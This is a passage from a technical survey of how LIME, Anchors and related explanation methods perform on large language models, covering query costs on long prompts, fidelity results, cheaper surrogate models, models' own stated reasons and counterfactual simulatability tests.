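Anchors needs a yes-or-no test of whether the output stayed the same. If the output is free text, someone would have to set a similarity cut-off, and a rule's precision would depend on that cut-off. No published test of Anchors on free-text output appears to exist. The experiments described below all use tasks with a fixed set of answers.

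### Long prompts and the number of queries

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the number of queries by starting with large units. Their method scores whole sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores again. Their version of LIME, C-LIME, makes a fixed number of queries per unit, such as ten. It also changes only a few units at a time, so its samples stay closer to the original prompt than LIME's.

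To estimate the cost of explaining one answer about a 6,000-word contract, we assume ten queries per unit and about 8,000 tokens per query. The contract has 60 paragraphs of four sentences, with 25 words per sentence. We use the 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4o, $2.50 per million input tokens.

| Units scored | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every word | 60,000 | $1,200 |
| Every sentence | 2,400 | $48 |
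| Paragraphs, then the sentences of three paragraphs, then the words of two sentences | 1,220 | $24 |

The last row assumes that the rest of the contract stays unchanged during the second and third steps. Anchors would need many queries at the word level because its first round compares every one-word rule. Even ten samples per rule would take 60,000 queries, and later rounds would add more.

LIME can fail to identify the words that matter when it uses too few samples. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied it with 1,000 samples to yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They then deleted the words with the largest weights and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. They reported a fall of zero for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, even after 100 deletions. This is unsurprising for a 6,000-word contract, since 1,000 samples cannot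 determine 6,000 weights. If the answer depends on a 50-word clause, 100 words chosen at random would include only about one word from it.

Focus-LIME uses a cheaper model to narrow the document down to a short passage, then queries the expensive model on versions in which only that passage changes. For GPT-4o on contracts, deleting the top 10 words now lowered the probability by 0.22, and deleting the top 100 lowered it by 0.75. On scientific papers, the probability fell by 0.10 and 0.41. Using GPT-4o for both steps gave almost the same results. But if a passage affects GPT-4o's output and not the cheaper model's, it can't appear in the explanation.

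### Fidelity on generated text

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their explanations by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the output score fell. Higher figures in the table are better. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the scores differ between models.

| Task and model | C-LIME | Local SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
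|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Answers from a paragraph, Flan-T5 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, in all five cases, though only by a small margin on Flan-UL2, by far the largest of the three models. Leave-one-out, which removes one unit at a time and needs only one query per unit, came close to C-LIME on DistilBart and Flan-T5. C-LIME's extra queries therefore helped only slightly on those two models, but they helped more on Flan-UL2.

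The ranking of methods also varies with the model. *Noiser* (2025) compares several methods on six open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In one set of results, LIME's faithfulness score averaged 0.44 and SHAP's 0.48. LIME did better than SHAP on both Llama models and worse on the other four.

A good score can be hard to interpret. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME on a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters. On medical triage cases, the model gave its decision a higher probability when it saw only the words with the largest LIME weights than when it saw the full description. The paper attributes this to filler sentences that made the model less certain. LIME had found words sufficient for the decision, but those words alone did not explain why the model was less confident on the full description.

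### Explanations from a cheaper model

A user can also compute the whole explanation on a cheaper model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that explaining 50 short inputs with LIME takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100 with GPT-4o. They instead fitted LIME's surrogate to a small model and tested whether the surrogate predicted the expensive model's labels on perturbed samples. The table shows some of their results on 2,210 film-review sentences, as the percentage of labels predicted correctly.

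| Surrogate fitted to | Same model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 98.8 | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 86.2 | 80.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 91.3 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 92.2 | 86.3 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 88.8 | 86.5 | 80.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is evidently a good substitute for GPT-4o on this task, but the first row shows that the task can be easy. The smallest model, used as the surrogate in that row, would be right 87.3% of the time for GPT-4o mini if all its predictions were reversed. It probably gives nearly every sample the same label, so always predicting the other label would score about as well. A score of 91.3% is much less impressive compared with that baseline.

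Liu and colleagues first run a statistical test on up to 50 inputs to check whether the cheaper model is an adequate substitute. It passes if its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own. They also use the expensive model whenever the two models' predictions differ. With the small models running locally, this method cut the cost of LIME explanations for GPT-4o by 82% to 93%, depending on the task.

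Such explanations can be useful in practice. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy on film reviews fell below 80%. Removing the examples with negative weights raised accuracy to 94.2% when the weights came from GPT-4o and 94.0% when they came from a cheaper model. Removing examples at random raised it to 87.1%. However, a substitute can only reveal behaviour that the two models share, so it is a poor choice for finding faults peculiar to GPT-4o.

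### Anchors for language models

The direct evidence on Anchors is limited to classification and yes-or-no questions. In the *MAnchors* experiments, ordinary anchors for Gemma 2 had an average coverage of 0.50 on news articles, far higher than on film reviews. Coverage here is the share of perturbed samples to which an anchor applies. If sampling keeps each word with probability one half, every one-word rule has a coverage of 0.50, however rare the word is in real articles.

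*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) uses concepts instead of words in explanations. An anchor might then be "the review praises the acting" instead of {"superb"}. The method tests such a rule by having a language model rewrite the review so that each chosen concept is present or absent. Separate checks found that 97.7% of the rewritten film reviews and 94.7% of the rewritten news articles met the requirements.

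For DeepSeek-V3, concepts raised the average coverage of anchors from 4.7% to 23.5% on film reviews and from 3.4% to 22.8% on fake news detection. For Qwen2.5-VL, which answered yes-or-no questions about photographs, coverage rose from 10.5% to 21.8% and precision from 75.4% to 93.1%. The ordinary anchors' 75.4% precision is far below the usual 95% threshold, so the test samples may have differed from those used in the search.

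A concept can apply to a new review that shares no words with the old one, which should make the rule easier to reuse. But readers have to judge whether the concept is present, and they may disagree about whether a review praises the acting, though not about whether it contains the word "superb".

All these measurements use perturbed samples. No published study appears to have tested a language model's anchors on held-out real texts, the way the 2018 paper tested anchors on held-out tabular data. No study appears to have directly tested whether people can use anchors to predict a language model's outputs, either. The study by Liu, Yu and Zhang included a test with 18 people, but it explained an image classifier.

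### Stated reasons and LIME on the same test

A language model can also write its own explanation, which takes one query instead of hundreds. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to identify the words behind its sentiment labels for film reviews. They scored its explanations on the same faithfulness tests as LIME and occlusion, which removes one word at a time. ChatGPT's explanations did about as well as those from the other two methods but often differed from them.

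A more recent comparison, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), favours LIME. It tests explanations that identify which input sentences led to a generated biography. Each explanation's score is how well the model reproduces its output from the chosen sentences alone, minus how well it does so when given only the rest of the input. With outputs compared by cosine similarity, LIME scored well above zero. The models' own explanations scored below zero, so the sentences they named were less useful than the ones they left out. The paper attributes LIME's result to words that the chosen sentences share with the output, so its lead may partly reflect the similarity measure. The scoring also puts short selections at a disadvantage, because the remaining text contains more information.

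Researchers can also use LIME to check whether a model's answer and its explanation depend on the same words. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) computes one set of weights for the answer and another for the explanation, then compares them. It uses LIME because an earlier version based on SHAP was practical for only about 100 examples, while LIME was practical for tens of thousands. A match is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because both can depend on the word "age" even if the explanation is wrong about whether age helped or hurt an applicant.

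*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit the explanations models give for their own answers. Asking for an explanation can change the answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. This variation between runs affects LIME too, since LIME may attribute it to the words it removed from a sample. Researchers can reduce the problem by making the model's output less random, but the explanation then describes the model at that setting.

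Models' explanations seem to improve with capability. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families by changing inputs and checking whether explanations reflected the changes that mattered. Larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful on all the study's measures. The 2023 result for ChatGPT may therefore understate what current models can do.

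### Counterfactual simulatability

Readers often take a stated reason as a general rule. If a model rejects a loan "because the applicant is under 25", they will expect it to reject other applicants under 25. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turns this expectation into a test called counterfactual simulatability. It works like the counterfactual simulation tests with people, except that the observer may also say that the explanation doesn't give enough information to predict the model's answer.

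The test produces two scores. Write M(x′) for the model's output on a new input, h(x′) for the observer's prediction, and α for a measure of similarity between inputs. Among the inputs on which the observer makes a prediction:

- simulation precision = the probability that h(x′) = M(x′);
- simulation generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over pairs of different inputs.

Simulation precision is similar to the "human precision" of the 2018 Anchors paper. It differs from an anchor's precision because the observer decides where the explanation applies. If an observer takes "under 25" to mean "young" and applies it to a 27-year-old, the resulting error lowers simulation precision but not the anchor's precision.

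Coverage is the share of inputs a reason applies to, and generality is how varied those inputs are. A reason that applies only to applicants under 25 has low coverage but high generality if they make up 2% of applicants and differ widely in job, income and region. Coverage is high and generality low when a reason applies to 90% of a set of nearly identical applications. Users still need coverage to know how often an explanation will help.

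*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the test to free text. The observer names a set of possible outputs, and the prediction is right if the model's output is in that set. An observer could score 100% by including almost every output, so the test counts only inputs for which the explanation considerably narrows the possibilities. Explanations helped more on tasks that require a skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

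Precision alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, because the observer might have predicted just as well without it. Recent studies therefore compare predictions with and without the explanation, and their results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations helped observers predict their decisions on tabular data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five language models as observers. Explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not improve the observers' predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate.

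The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A decision based on tabular data often depends on a few columns that an explanation can include, but a strange answer to an open-ended question may have no short explanation.

Comparing readers' predictions of a model's output with and without the explanation would also be a useful check on anchors. If a language model labels 95% of reviews containing "superb" as positive, the rule {"superb"} has 95% precision on those reviews. But a reader who knows what "superb" means would probably have predicted the positive label without the rule.
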